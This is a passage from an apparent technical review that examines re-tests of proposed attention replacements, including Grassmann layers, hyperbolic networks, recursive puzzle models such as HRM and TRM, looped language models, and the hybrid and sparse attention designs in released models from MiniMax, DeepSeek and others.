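The paper-discussion site alphaXiv repeated both experiments and published the results in its paper-implementations repository. Its description of the trained models, *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2026), covers Transformer and Grassmann models with 6 or 12 layers and blocks of 128 or 256 tokens. The best Grassmann model had a perplexity of 244.61, 45 percent higher than the best Transformer's 168.68.

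Those two models both had 12 layers, but the Transformer used blocks of 256 tokens and the Grassmann model used blocks of 128. A longer block gives a model more context, which could favour the Transformer. However, 244.61 was the best of the four Grassmann scores, so the Grassmann model with 12 layers and 256-token blocks cannot have done better. The gap between the 12-layer models with 256-token blocks is therefore at least 45 percent, about four times the 11 percent that Zhang reported for the same depth and block length. By the same reasoning, the gap with 128-token blocks is at most 45 percent.

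Most of the change came from the baseline. At 12 layers and 256 tokens, alphaXiv's Transformer had a perplexity 28 percent lower than Zhang's, while its Grassmann model improved on Zhang's by at most 6 percent. Differences in data preparation could explain part of this, but the most likely explanation is that Zhang's Transformer was poorly trained. Similarly, a better-trained Transformer removed most of S4's lead on Long Range Arena.

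Zhang's formulas pair each token with later ones, which would give a model access to the tokens it has to predict. The Grassmann models that alphaXiv trained cannot have done this, because their perplexities are far too high for models with that access. A direct test is to change one token and check that the outputs at earlier positions stay the same.

On SNLI, alphaXiv's Grassmann head scored 71.25 percent and its attention head 66.71. The gap is about 446 examples, too large to be sampling error. But both scores are far below the 85 percent in Zhang's experiment, so something in the setup or training differed. Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018 that a classifier can get about 67 percent on SNLI from the second sentence alone, so the attention head did no better than a model that cannot compare the two sentences. The result favours the Grassmann layer, but it does not show which head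 is better when both are properly trained.

### A Grassmann head for satellite images

*Quantum-Grassmann-Plücker Token Mixing for Deep Learning-Based Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Farahkhah, Lagap and colleagues, 2026) reports an image experiment with the control that the SNLI comparison lacked. The researchers classified tornado damage to buildings from satellite images taken before and after the storm. They froze a pretrained image Transformer and trained different heads on its output. The table gives percentage accuracy on tornadoes that were in the training data and on one that was not.

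| Head | Trained parameters | Tornadoes in training data | New tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token mixing | 199,428 | 80.55 | 59.25 |
| Attention | 725,508 | 79.35 | 62.43 |
| Grassmann | 773,700 | 81.13 | 61.95 |
| Grassmann with added squared features | 779,880 | 83.46 | 66.45 |

On familiar tornadoes, the head without mixing beat the attention head, and the plain Grassmann head was less than one point ahead of the head without mixing. The Grassmann head's lead over attention there is therefore weak evidence for the Grassmann layer. On the new tornado, attention and Grassmann mixing both helped, and their scores were nearly equal.

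The best result for this family of layers comes from the extended version, which adds squares of learned features to the Plücker coordinates and leads attention by four points on the new tornado. That lead depends on how the damage classes, which differ greatly in size, are weighted. When each class counts equally, attention leads by 62.17 percent to 60.98. Farahkhah and colleagues used a single random seed, so the spread between training runs is unknown. All the heads received features that a Transformer had computed with attention.

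### Hyperbolic networks and a faulty baseline

Hyperbolic networks for graphs (sets of nodes joined by links) have been studied for longer than the Grassmann layer, and many papers reported that they beat flat networks on tree-like graphs. Katsman and Gilbert (2024), in *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning*, traced much of this advantage to an error in widely used code that Chami and colleagues released in 2019.

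Two lines of the code forced the flat network's vectors into a ball of radius 1. The network predicts links from the distance between nodes, so this limited how far apart it could place unconnected nodes. Katsman and Gilbert removed the two lines, made a small numerical correction and retrained the network.

| Task | Flat, original | Flat, corrected | Best hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, predicting links | 72.6 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
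| Disease-M, predicting links | 55.3 | 99.1 | 78.1 |
| Airport, predicting links | 89.8 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Disease, classifying nodes | 28.8 | 80.3 | 96.0 |
| Airport, classifying nodes | 68.6 | 95.9 | 97.4 |

Disease and Disease-M are perfect trees, so hyperbolic space should help most on them. For link prediction, the score is the percent chance that the network ranks a real link above a false one, so random guessing scores 50. For node classification, the score combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels the network finds.

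The corrected network matched or beat the best hyperbolic one at predicting links in both trees and came close on Airport. It used only each node's features, not the graph, so those link tasks could not show whether a hyperbolic representation of the tree was useful. Later papers repeated the error by reusing the code and its baseline scores.

Katsman and Gilbert also found a mismatch between the low-distortion theorem and the networks. The theorem applies to positions chosen to match distances in the tree, whereas the networks mapped each node's features into hyperbolic space, and those features may not be arranged like a tree.

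Some results still favour hyperbolic networks. On node classification in Disease, the best one led by almost 16 points even after the correction. Katsman and Gilbert also built a harder test, Tree1111, a tree of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 nodes with random features that carry no information about the links. The flat network scored 54.4 on it, and a standard flat graph network, which averages features over neighbouring nodes, scored 55.5. The hyperbolic network HyboNet scored 68.4. The networks differ in more than curvature, so the test does not isolate the effect of geometry, but it does include a case where a flat treatment of the graph fails.

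The advantage depended on the node features carrying no information. In a variant, each node's features were γ times its parent's features plus random noise. With γ at 0.4 or higher, the flat network solved the task from the features alone. Language models learn their token vectors, so they can encode similar information in a flat space. This is one reason not to expect the Tree1111 result to carry over to text.

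Hyperbolic models also kept a small lead over flat ones on WN18RR, a graph of relations between word meanings, when the vectors had only 32 entries. Models were scored by the average of 1 divided by the rank they gave the correct answer. A flat model scored 0.463 and the corresponding hyperbolic model scored 0.472. More tuning raised the flat model's score to 0.466. A lead with such short vectors fits the theory, but large language models use far longer ones.

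### HELM's scores and guessing

In HELM, He and colleagues test hyperbolic space directly on language. They trained hyperbolic and flat models of the same size on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, then gave them five multiple-choice tests. One test has five options per question and the others normally have four, so guessing would average 24.0 percent.

| Size | Type of model | Flat | Hyperbolic |
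|---|---|---|---|
| 115 million | Ordinary feedforward layers | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| 120 million | Several experts per layer | 22.8 | 24.2 |
| 1 billion | Several experts per layer | 23.9 | 24.9 |

The hyperbolic models won 14 of the 15 comparisons on individual tests. But all the averages are within about a point of guessing, so neither kind of model had learned much of what the tests measure. On MMLU, a model that gives the same letter every time scores between about 23 and 27 percent, depending on the letter, because the correct answers are not spread evenly. All the MMLU scores here, from 23.6 to 25.9, fall in that range. A slight preference for one letter could also affect several tests at once, so the 14 wins are not 14 independent pieces of evidence.

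The 120-million-parameter HELM model scores 23.5 on ARC, a science test, in the paper's main comparison and 24.1 in an additional experiment. This difference suggests that the noise is as large as some of the claimed gains. A version in which every expert had the same curvature averaged 23.7, half a point below the version with varied curvatures. That gap is too small to show that varying the curvature helps.

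The flat models used the same data, tokenizer and learning rates as the hyperbolic ones, which makes the setup better controlled than many. But hyperbolic training took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long. The billion-parameter HELM model needed about 72 hours on four GPUs, compared with 40 for the flat model, which could have trained on 1.8 times as many tokens in those 72 hours. Perplexity on new text would distinguish models of this size far better than multiple-choice tests on which they score close to chance.

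### Spheres, symmetry and mixing between streams

Geometric constraints that leave attention in place have stronger results, though these also come mainly from the groups that proposed them. Loshchilov and colleagues report that nGPT, which keeps its vectors on a sphere, needs 4 to 20 times fewer training steps, depending on the length of the texts. Training time falls by less because each step takes longer. If a step takes 1.8 times as long, for example, a tenfold reduction in steps reduces training time by a factor of 5.6.

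Small differences in loss can also produce such multiples. Under the Olmo team's scaling law for Transformers, four times as much data at the scale of Olmo 3 would lower the loss by only about 0.04. Tuning the baseline better could close part of a gap that size, as it did in comparisons with new optimizers, so nGPT needs an outside re-test.

*Training nGPT* compares normalised and ordinary versions of the same hybrid of attention and Mamba-2, which removes one source of mismatch. But it treats nGPT as a recipe that combines normalisation with changes to the architecture and the optimizer. Any gain can therefore be attributed only to the whole recipe, unless an ablation removes the unit-length constraint and keeps everything else.

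The evidence for building symmetry into a model is clearer, but it comes from data with a known physical symmetry, which text lacks. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers with and without built-in symmetry to predict how rigid bodies move and collide. The symmetric models learned more from the same amount of data. Ordinary Transformers could close that gap if they trained for long enough on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples, but the symmetric models predicted better at every compute budget tested. These budgets count operations, not time, so the advantage could be smaller in practice if the symmetric models run on slower software.

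Xie and colleagues tested manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which run several parallel streams between layers, by comparing three versions of a 27-billion-parameter model. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the ordinary model scored 43.8, the version with unconstrained streams 48.9 and the constrained version 51.0. On DROP, a reading test, the scores were 47.0, 51.6 and 53.9. About two thirds of the improvement came from adding streams. The constraint, whose main purpose is stable training, added roughly two points on each test.

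### Does attention perform kernel PCA?

Some geometric claims describe what ordinary attention already does. Teo and Nguyen (2024) argued that attention performs kernel principal component analysis. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and the kernel version does this after a nonlinear transformation. On this account, an attention layer's output gives the query's position along the main directions of the keys. If so, the keys determine what the value vectors should be after training, which researchers can check.

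Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, calculated the predicted values for ten image Transformers and compared them with the learned ones. None of the 114,000 comparisons showed a match within a small tolerance. They also used a looser measure, cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was at most 0.32, even when they paired the predicted and learned vectors as favourably as possible. Pairing vectors this way produces some similarity even between unrelated ones. In nine language models, the average ranged from 0.21 to 0.57, which is higher in some cases but still well below the 1 that identical vectors would give.

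The original argument also relied on an error that fell during training. Sarıtaş and Yıldız found that this error measures the difference between two quantities, one of which stayed near 0.001 while the other was roughly a thousand times larger. If the larger one falls from 7 to 1, the error falls by about the same amount, but the two quantities still differ by a factor of a thousand. The original plot hid these magnitudes by showing the logarithm of the error without saying so.

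A third piece of evidence was the eigenvalues, which measure how much the transformed keys vary along each main direction. Teo and Nguyen reported a maximum of about 648, while Sarıtaş and Yıldız found maxima between about 0.0001 and 0.0003. Sarıtaş and Yıldız had to rescale the keys in some models because of numerical problems, but this changed the largest eigenvalues by at most a factor of about five, far too little to explain the discrepancy.

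Their results count against this account, but attention may still perform some other kind of projection. Teo and Nguyen also proposed a modified attention layer based on their theory, which may still be useful even if the theory is wrong. Similarly, a good benchmark score for a design such as the Grassmann layer would not confirm the theory of meaning or reasoning that motivated it.

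## Re-testing the reasoning claims of small recurrent models

In 2025, two small recurrent models reportedly scored higher than much larger language models on hard puzzles. Their designers called solving these puzzles reasoning, which made their claims testable, unlike Zhang's idea of reasoning as movement across a manifold. Several groups have since run experiments to find out what produced the scores.

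### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a network of 27 million parameters, known as HRM, that takes in a whole puzzle and outputs the completed grid. Its intermediate steps stay in hidden vectors and never appear as text, which is called latent reasoning. Two modules update each other at different rates:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times

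z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

Here x is the puzzle, z_L is the state of the fast, low-level module, and z_H is the state of the slow, high-level module. Wang and colleagues modelled this arrangement on the brain. They say the high-level module does abstract planning and the low-level module handles detailed computation.

Each of HRM's two modules is a stack of four Transformer layers with full attention, so HRM does not replace attention. Its recurrence runs through depth, with the same layers processing the same puzzle many times, whereas Mamba's recurrence runs along the text. In the standard setting, each round has two cycles of two low-level updates and one high-level update, which amounts to 24 layers. HRM runs up to 16 rounds, the equivalent of 384 layers.

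Training compares HRM's answer with the correct solution after every round, adjusts the parameters and carries the states over to the next round. To save memory, it computes gradients only through the last update of each module. This one-step gradient is a sound approximation only if the states have almost stopped changing by then.

Wang and colleagues tested HRM on three kinds of puzzle. ARC-AGI tasks show two or three pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its transformed output, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and 5.0 percent on the harder second version. HRM also solved 55.0 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus and found the shortest path in 74.5 percent of large mazes. The language models in the comparison solved none of the Sudokus or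 mazes.

The abstract describes HRM's Sudoku and maze results as "nearly perfect" and says the model needed only 1,000 training examples. But with 1,000 examples, HRM scored 55.0 percent on Sudoku and 74.5 percent on mazes. It reached near-perfect Sudoku accuracy after training on 3.8 million puzzles.

Wang and colleagues also argue that HRM escapes the theoretical limits of fixed-depth Transformers because it can run any algorithm given enough time and memory. But with a maximum of 16 rounds, HRM is also a fixed-depth network, so the same limits apply. It could escape them only if the number of rounds grew with problem size.

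### ARC Prize's ablations

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, published its own analysis of HRM. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32 percent on 100 hidden tasks from the first version of the benchmark and 2 percent on 120 from the second. HRM had scored about 41 percent on the first version's public tasks. ARC Prize considered the drop to 32 percent large but within normal variation, and would have expected a score of 10 percent or less if HRM had merely overfitted the public tasks. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 9 points in either direction.

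ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time, starting with the hierarchy. A plain Transformer with the same number of parameters, trained in the same pipeline, came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning. With a single round, the two were level. HRM used more compute than the Transformer, which may explain some of the gap.

The rounds of refinement mattered much more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with 16 rounds but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one round. HRM's learned rule for when to stop changed the score by only a few points compared with always running 16 rounds.

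Data augmentation was also important. Wang and colleagues had made 1,000 variants of each task through changes such as rotating and flipping the grids and swapping colours. ARC Prize got nearly the same score with 300 variants, and came within 4 percent of the maximum with 30. HRM also solves variants of each test puzzle and takes a vote among the answers, but reducing the number of votes lowered the score less than reducing the number of training variants.

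HRM was originally trained on example pairs from 960 tasks, including the 400 evaluation tasks. This was not cheating, because the test answers stayed hidden. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the examples from those 400 tasks alone, its score fell only from 41 to 31 percent. HRM therefore kept about three quarters of its performance without learning anything from the other 560 tasks.

HRM needs to train on these examples because it doesn't receive them when it answers. Suppose the rule of a task is to mirror the grid. A person can work out the rule from the example pairs and then apply it to the test grid. HRM receives only the test grid and an identifier for the task and its variant. It must have learned in training that this identifier stands for mirroring, so it can't attempt a task whose identifier was absent from its training.

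HRM's designers told ARC Prize that they had tried giving the model the example pairs as input instead of identifiers. They said this worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but that identifiers did significantly better on ARC itself, which has few examples. ARC Prize did not check this. The explanation is plausible, but the published scores come from the version with identifiers, so they don't measure how well HRM infers a rule from examples in its input.

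### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has one two-layer network instead of two four-layer networks. The network keeps a current answer y and a set of working vectors z. It updates z six times, using the puzzle and the current answer, and then uses z to revise y. It runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. The paper also dropped the biological rationale, the one-step gradient and the extra pass through the network that HRM's stopping rule required in training. For Sudoku, TRM works best when attention is replaced with a fixed-size network that mixes all 81 cells.

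| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer, direct answer | 27 million | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 | 74.7 | 85.3 |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 29.6 | 2.4 | 87.4 | 0.0 |

The first row is the baseline from the HRM paper, a plain Transformer that lacked both the hierarchy and repeated refinement, so comparing it with HRM doesn't show that the hierarchy is essential. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary of ARC Prize's results, HRM scored 19 percent on ARC-AGI-1 when trained without repeated refinement, about the same as the plain Transformer.

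ARC Prize's results suggested that recursion within each round adds little. Jolicoeur-Martineau replied that it can add a great deal if training sends gradients through a full recursion, and tested this on Sudoku by altering one part of TRM at a time:

| Change to TRM | Sudoku accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for y and z | 82.4 |
| No averaging of parameters over training | 79.9 |
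| Four layers with fewer repeats | 79.5 |
| Attention | 74.7 |
| Fewer recursions | 73.7 |
| A single set of vectors in place of y and z | 71.9 |
| One-step gradient | 56.5 |

With HRM's one-step gradient, TRM does barely better than HRM. The losses in the table add up to about 93 points, but TRM leads HRM by only 32, so the effects overlap and can't be treated as separate contributions. TRM's lead on ARC-AGI-1 was much smaller, at 4.3 points. Jolicoeur-Martineau concedes that nobody has explained why recursion beats a larger, deeper network, and suspects that small networks overfit less when examples are scarce.

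Other work also found the two-speed hierarchy unnecessary. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, replaced HRM's two modules with a single eight-layer one. The single module did as well or slightly better on Sudoku, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. This is consistent with TRM's lower score with a single set of vectors, because that score, 71.9 percent, is still well above HRM's 55.0. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites several more studies that cast doubt on the hierarchy, including one in which a plain looped Transformer did well on ARC-AGI.

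### Task identifiers and voting

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) examined the trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize had used to verify the model's scores. It solved 40 percent of the 400 public tasks when given the correct task identifiers, but none when given a blank identifier or one from another task. A large drop is unsurprising, since only the identifier indicates which rule the network should apply. Still, the score of zero shows that the network could not work out any of the rules from the test grids alone.

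Voting over 1,000 variants also contributed to the score. With a single attempt at the original grid, accuracy was 29.25 percent, so voting accounts for 43 of the 160 tasks solved. The HRM paper's Sudoku and maze scores involved no voting.

Recursion at test time added little on these tasks. Accuracy rose from 38.25 percent after the first step to 40.5 percent after the last. This fits ARC Prize's finding that refinement matters mostly during training. Wang and colleagues had also observed that extra rounds help on Sudoku but hardly help on ARC-AGI, where solutions need only a few transformations.

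### Guessing or reasoning

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026), a mechanistic study of how HRM reaches its answers, found that the model can solve extremely hard Sudokus but sometimes fails on one with a single empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it often found the solution and then changed it to a wrong one in later rounds, keeping a stable answer only about 75 percent of the time. This violates the one-step gradient's assumption that HRM's states stop changing once it has the answer. HRM had been trained only on very hard puzzles, so its training included little work on nearly finished ones. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles fixed the problem and raised accuracy on the hard ones from 55.0 to 59.9 percent.

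Ren and Liu also followed individual puzzles from round to round. The error typically stayed level for many rounds and then dropped to zero at once. In some failures, the states settled on a wrong answer with few rule violations. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses at solutions instead of improving them step by step. They then gave it more guesses by perturbing the input and exploiting random variation in training. Together with the easier puzzles, this raised accuracy to 96.9 percent. This large improvement is weak support for the guessing theory, because combining many attempts helps most models.

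In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) instead describe HRM's behavior as "constraint-aware iterative refinement". In their Sudoku tests, HRM and two simpler recurrent Transformers corrected more cells with each round, while networks without repeated refinement stayed at more than 30 wrong cells. One of the simpler recurrent models solved slightly more puzzles than HRM.

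These smooth curves are averages, so they don't rule out sudden jumps. If ten puzzles each jump to the correct answer in a different round, their average error falls steadily. Ren and Liu found smooth averages made up of abrupt individual curves.

Rodrigues and Kang's interventions are stronger evidence that HRM's states hold a developing solution. Setting the high-level state to zero in the last Sudoku round lowered cell accuracy by 26 points, compared with about 7 in the first. Replacing that state with one from another puzzle shifted the output towards that puzzle's digits. On mazes, however, the low-level state held most of the developing path. Replacing it with one from another maze, from the fourth step onwards, reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points. The modules therefore have no fixed roles as planner and worker, contrary to the rationale for the hierarchy.

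Solving these Sudokus also normally involves guessing. Wang and colleagues measured the puzzles' difficulty using a conventional solver that guesses only when its logical rules run out, and it backtracked 22 times per puzzle on average. Unlike HRM, such a solver detects and undoes every wrong guess.

### One kind of puzzle or many

The Sudoku and maze scores show that these models generalise within one family of puzzles. The test puzzles are new, but they follow the same rules as the puzzles used in training. This skill may not transfer to puzzles with other rules. The TRM design that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes, even after training on them.

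ARC-AGI comes closer to testing reasoning across tasks, because each task has its own rule. But with HRM and TRM, training finds the rule by fitting parameters to the examples, and the finished network only applies it. The hidden-task score shows that the whole procedure, including training, can solve unfamiliar tasks. This is a real achievement for such a small model, but a new task requires more training. ARC Prize compares this procedure to program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that reproduces given examples.

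A language model usually gets the examples in its prompt and answers without changing its parameters. HRM's 40.3 percent and o3-mini-high's 34.5 percent therefore measure different abilities. To show reasoning across tasks, a small recurrent model would have to solve unfamiliar kinds of puzzles from rules or examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed.

General models have overtaken the small ones. Jolicoeur-Martineau's own comparison listed Grok 4 at 66.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1. On 10 November 2026, a table in AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI* listed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 both at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and at 95 and 89.2 percent respectively on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the benchmark, uses interactive tasks in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent when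 it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

These scores don't show that one architecture is better than another, because the models differ greatly in size and training. The small models are also still cheap. ARC Prize's HRM run cost $1.48 per ARC-AGI-1 task, including training, while the run that scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 cost $19,000 in total.

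### Looped language models

Looped language models apply recurrence in depth to ordinary text by running the same layers several times for each token. Ouro has up to 2.6 billion parameters and uses four loops, and Huginn has 3.5 billion and uses 32. Both have matched much larger models on some tests. But *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that four loops take about four times the computation of one, so the fair comparison is with a model of about 10.4 billion parameters for Ouro and 112 billion for Huginn.

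Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the trade-off in 116 training runs. They added looping to the usual scaling law by replacing the number of parameters with an effective number:

N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once counts the parameters in layers that run once, N_rec counts those in the looped layers, and r is the number of loops. If φ were 1, looping a layer would be as good as adding new ones, and if it were 0, looping would add nothing. The estimate of φ was 0.46, with a 95 percent interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block four times is therefore worth about 1.9 separate blocks but takes as much compute as four. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

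At equal compute, looping made prediction worse. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier matched comparisons in which looped models were also worse at prediction and factual knowledge but did as well as or better than non-looped models on reasoning benchmarks. Average loss could hide such an advantage, as it hid Mamba's weakness at copying.

As with TRM, the training method matters. When Schwethelm and colleagues computed gradients through only the last few loops, φ fell to 0.38. Hyper-connections, the parallel streams that DeepSeek's researchers later constrained, raised φ to 0.65. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) reports that models with two loops and full gradients nearly matched the best ordinary models at the same compute while using substantially fewer parameters.

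Gao and colleagues report that looping helped at a larger scale. Their model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters, uses 2 billion of them for each token, and runs every layer twice. It substantially outperformed an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model trained on the same data for about the same time. By a rough formula, Loopie did 42 percent more computation per token, but storing fewer layers freed memory for larger batches, which kept the GPUs busier. The result supports looping as a way to use hardware efficiently, though the benefit could be smaller where memory is less of a constraint. Loopie's final reasoning scores also reflect a new post-training method, so they don't isolate the effect of looping.

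In May 2026, HRM's developers released HRM-Text, a language model with a billion parameters and two stacks of layers in a nested loop (Sapient Intelligence, 2026). They claimed competitive performance from a thousandth of the training tokens that leading models need. The model card, Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, describes the training data as structured public datasets, whereas most language models train on broad web text. Crediting the hierarchy for the reduction in training tokens would require comparing HRM-Text with a plain looped Transformer trained on the same data, the kind of control that matched HRM on Sudoku.

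## Evidence from released models and company announcements

Few outside groups can afford to retrain a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so most evidence about attention replacements at that size comes from the companies that build and sell the models. A release does show, as small matched runs can't, that a design can be trained at full scale, post-trained and served (run for many users at once), and that a company judged it good enough to invest in.

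A release doesn't show which component made the model good. Raschka points out that nobody can credit a hybrid's quality or speed to its mix of layers without a matched ablation. Companies also seldom describe the designs they tried and dropped, so the public record overrepresents successes.

### Designs in the open-weight families

Several families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, include large hybrids. Raschka gives their layer counts:

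| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion parameters | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 |
| Kimi Linear | 20 Kimi Delta Attention | 7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 |
| Ling 2.5 | 7 Lightning Attention for each attention layer | |

The ratios range from about three to seven recurrent layers per attention layer, close to the three to six found in controlled comparisons of much smaller models. Alibaba kept the same ratio in Qwen when it made the model five times as large.

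Nvidia's choice of Mamba-2 for Nemotron is more surprising, because the Olmo team's Mamba-2 hybrid had fallen behind a Transformer at 1 billion parameters. Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, accepts a million tokens and was the fastest model in its size class at release, according to *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. A layer that ranked low in one set of matched runs can evidently still work in a competitive product. Mamba-2 may not be the only source of the speed, because Nvidia also redesigned the feedforward layers and trained the model to predict several tokens at once. Predicting several tokens helps with speculative decoding, in which software drafts tokens with little computation and the full model checks them together.

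Ling's developers report 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 on texts of 32,000 tokens. Both models have roughly a trillion parameters, but they differ in how many they use for each token, so this too is a comparison of whole systems.

DeepSeek chose sparse attention for V3.2 and V4. V3.2 runs its indexer over the whole text, while V4 compresses the text first. One of V4's two mechanisms runs the indexer over the compressed text, and the other compresses much more heavily and attends to all of the result. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, estimate that at about 52,000 tokens V3.2's indexer needs as much computation as the attention it serves, and at a million tokens it needs 16 times as much. They work for a competitor, Subquadratic, but their calculation follows from the fact that the indexer's work grows quadratically with the length of the text. DeepSeek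 halved the price of access to its model when it introduced sparse attention, according to *DeepSeek tests “sparse attention” to slash AI processing costs*. The cut suggests real savings, though prices also reflect competition and profit margins.

Other developers have since adopted sparse attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey, lists examples in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, LongCat and MiniMax-M3.

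The designs of closed models are mostly secret. According to the article on DeepSeek's price cut, Western companies have not disclosed how much they use sparse attention, so outsiders cannot cite those companies' best models as evidence for or against full attention.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax provides the best-documented case of a developer giving up a hybrid. Its early models, MiniMax-Text-01 and M1, combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. M2, a model with 230 billion parameters, uses full attention in all 62 layers. In October 2025, Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explained the company's reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, 2025).

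While MiniMax was developing Text-01, its hybrids looked as good as full attention on MMLU, BBH, a mathematics test and a long-text test. At larger scale, they showed clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts in sequence. Sun's team devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but could not tell whether the match would hold at a still larger scale. Harder tasks also need more computation to distinguish a real difference from noise, which made this expensive to check.

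Sun gives no scores for the deficit, so its size is hard to judge. A deficit is consistent with Ye and colleagues' theorem that recurrent layers can't replace missing attention layers in chained lookups, but the theorem applies only to impossibly long texts.

Software was the other obstacle. Sun estimated that linear attention should in theory need less compute than full attention once the text reaches a few thousand tokens. In practice, memory access limited the speed of many linear layers, even in training. These layers were also more sensitive to low-precision numbers, and MiniMax had met serious precision problems during M1's reinforcement learning. Two standard ways of speeding up generation also needed new solutions: speculative decoding, and prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when many requests begin with the same text. Sun expected all these problems to be solvable.

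MiniMax also tried sliding windows for M2. It took a partly trained model with full attention, restricted some of the attention to a window and continued training. According to the company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), these experiments ran for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Raschka summarises the results in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. At 32,000 tokens, both versions scored 99 on two RULER tasks. At 128,000 tokens, the full-attention model scored 90 at finding the most common words in a text, and the sliding-window version scored 72. After fine-tuning, the sliding-window model did better on two agent tests and a test of following instructions, but worse on graduate-level science questions and two coding benchmarks.

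Sun explains the losses on long texts by arguing that some attention heads learn early in pretraining to retrieve distant tokens, and later training hardly changes them. If so, the experiment is evidence against converting a trained model to sliding windows, but much weaker evidence against training with them from the start, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3. The failure of the Lightning hybrids also doesn't show that hybrids fail in general. Lightning Attention is only one kind of recurrent layer, and Ling's developers later used it in a trillion-parameter model.

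### MiniMax's move to sparse attention

MiniMax abandoned full attention again in 2026, this time for sparse attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the layer used in M3. It divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens, and a small index network scores them. Each group of heads that shares keys and values then reads 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens, always including the block that contains the current token. The team chose this approach partly because it can reuse most of the software written for ordinary attention, which addresses much of the complaint about immature tools.

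Their evidence is stronger than a release alone. They trained a 109-billion-parameter model from scratch on 3 trillion tokens with each kind of attention, and the two performed about equally well. They also report that a trained full-attention model can be converted to block selection with almost no loss. Conversion to sliding windows lost more, probably because a window cuts off distant tokens, while block selection can still select any of them.

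Lai and colleagues give formulas for the number of operations on a text of N tokens:

full attention: 2HdN²

sparse attention: GcN² + 4HdN × 2,048

H is the number of query heads, d the number of entries in each, G the number of sets of keys and values, and c the number of entries in each index vector. With H = 64, G = 4 and d = c = 128, a text of 1,048,576 tokens needs 28.4 times fewer operations, the reduction that Lai and colleagues report. The index network accounts for 89 percent of the remaining operations. Its operation count also grows with N², so the saving in this configuration cannot exceed 32-fold, however long the text is.

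The measured speedups were smaller than the reduction in operations. On Nvidia's H800 chip with a million tokens, reading the prompt was 14.2 times faster and generation was 7.6 times faster. A few weeks earlier, MiniMax had advertised 9.7 times for reading and 15.6 times for generation, according to *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026). The first figure rose by about half and the second fell by about half, so such multiples evidently depend heavily on test conditions.

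### The launch of SubQ

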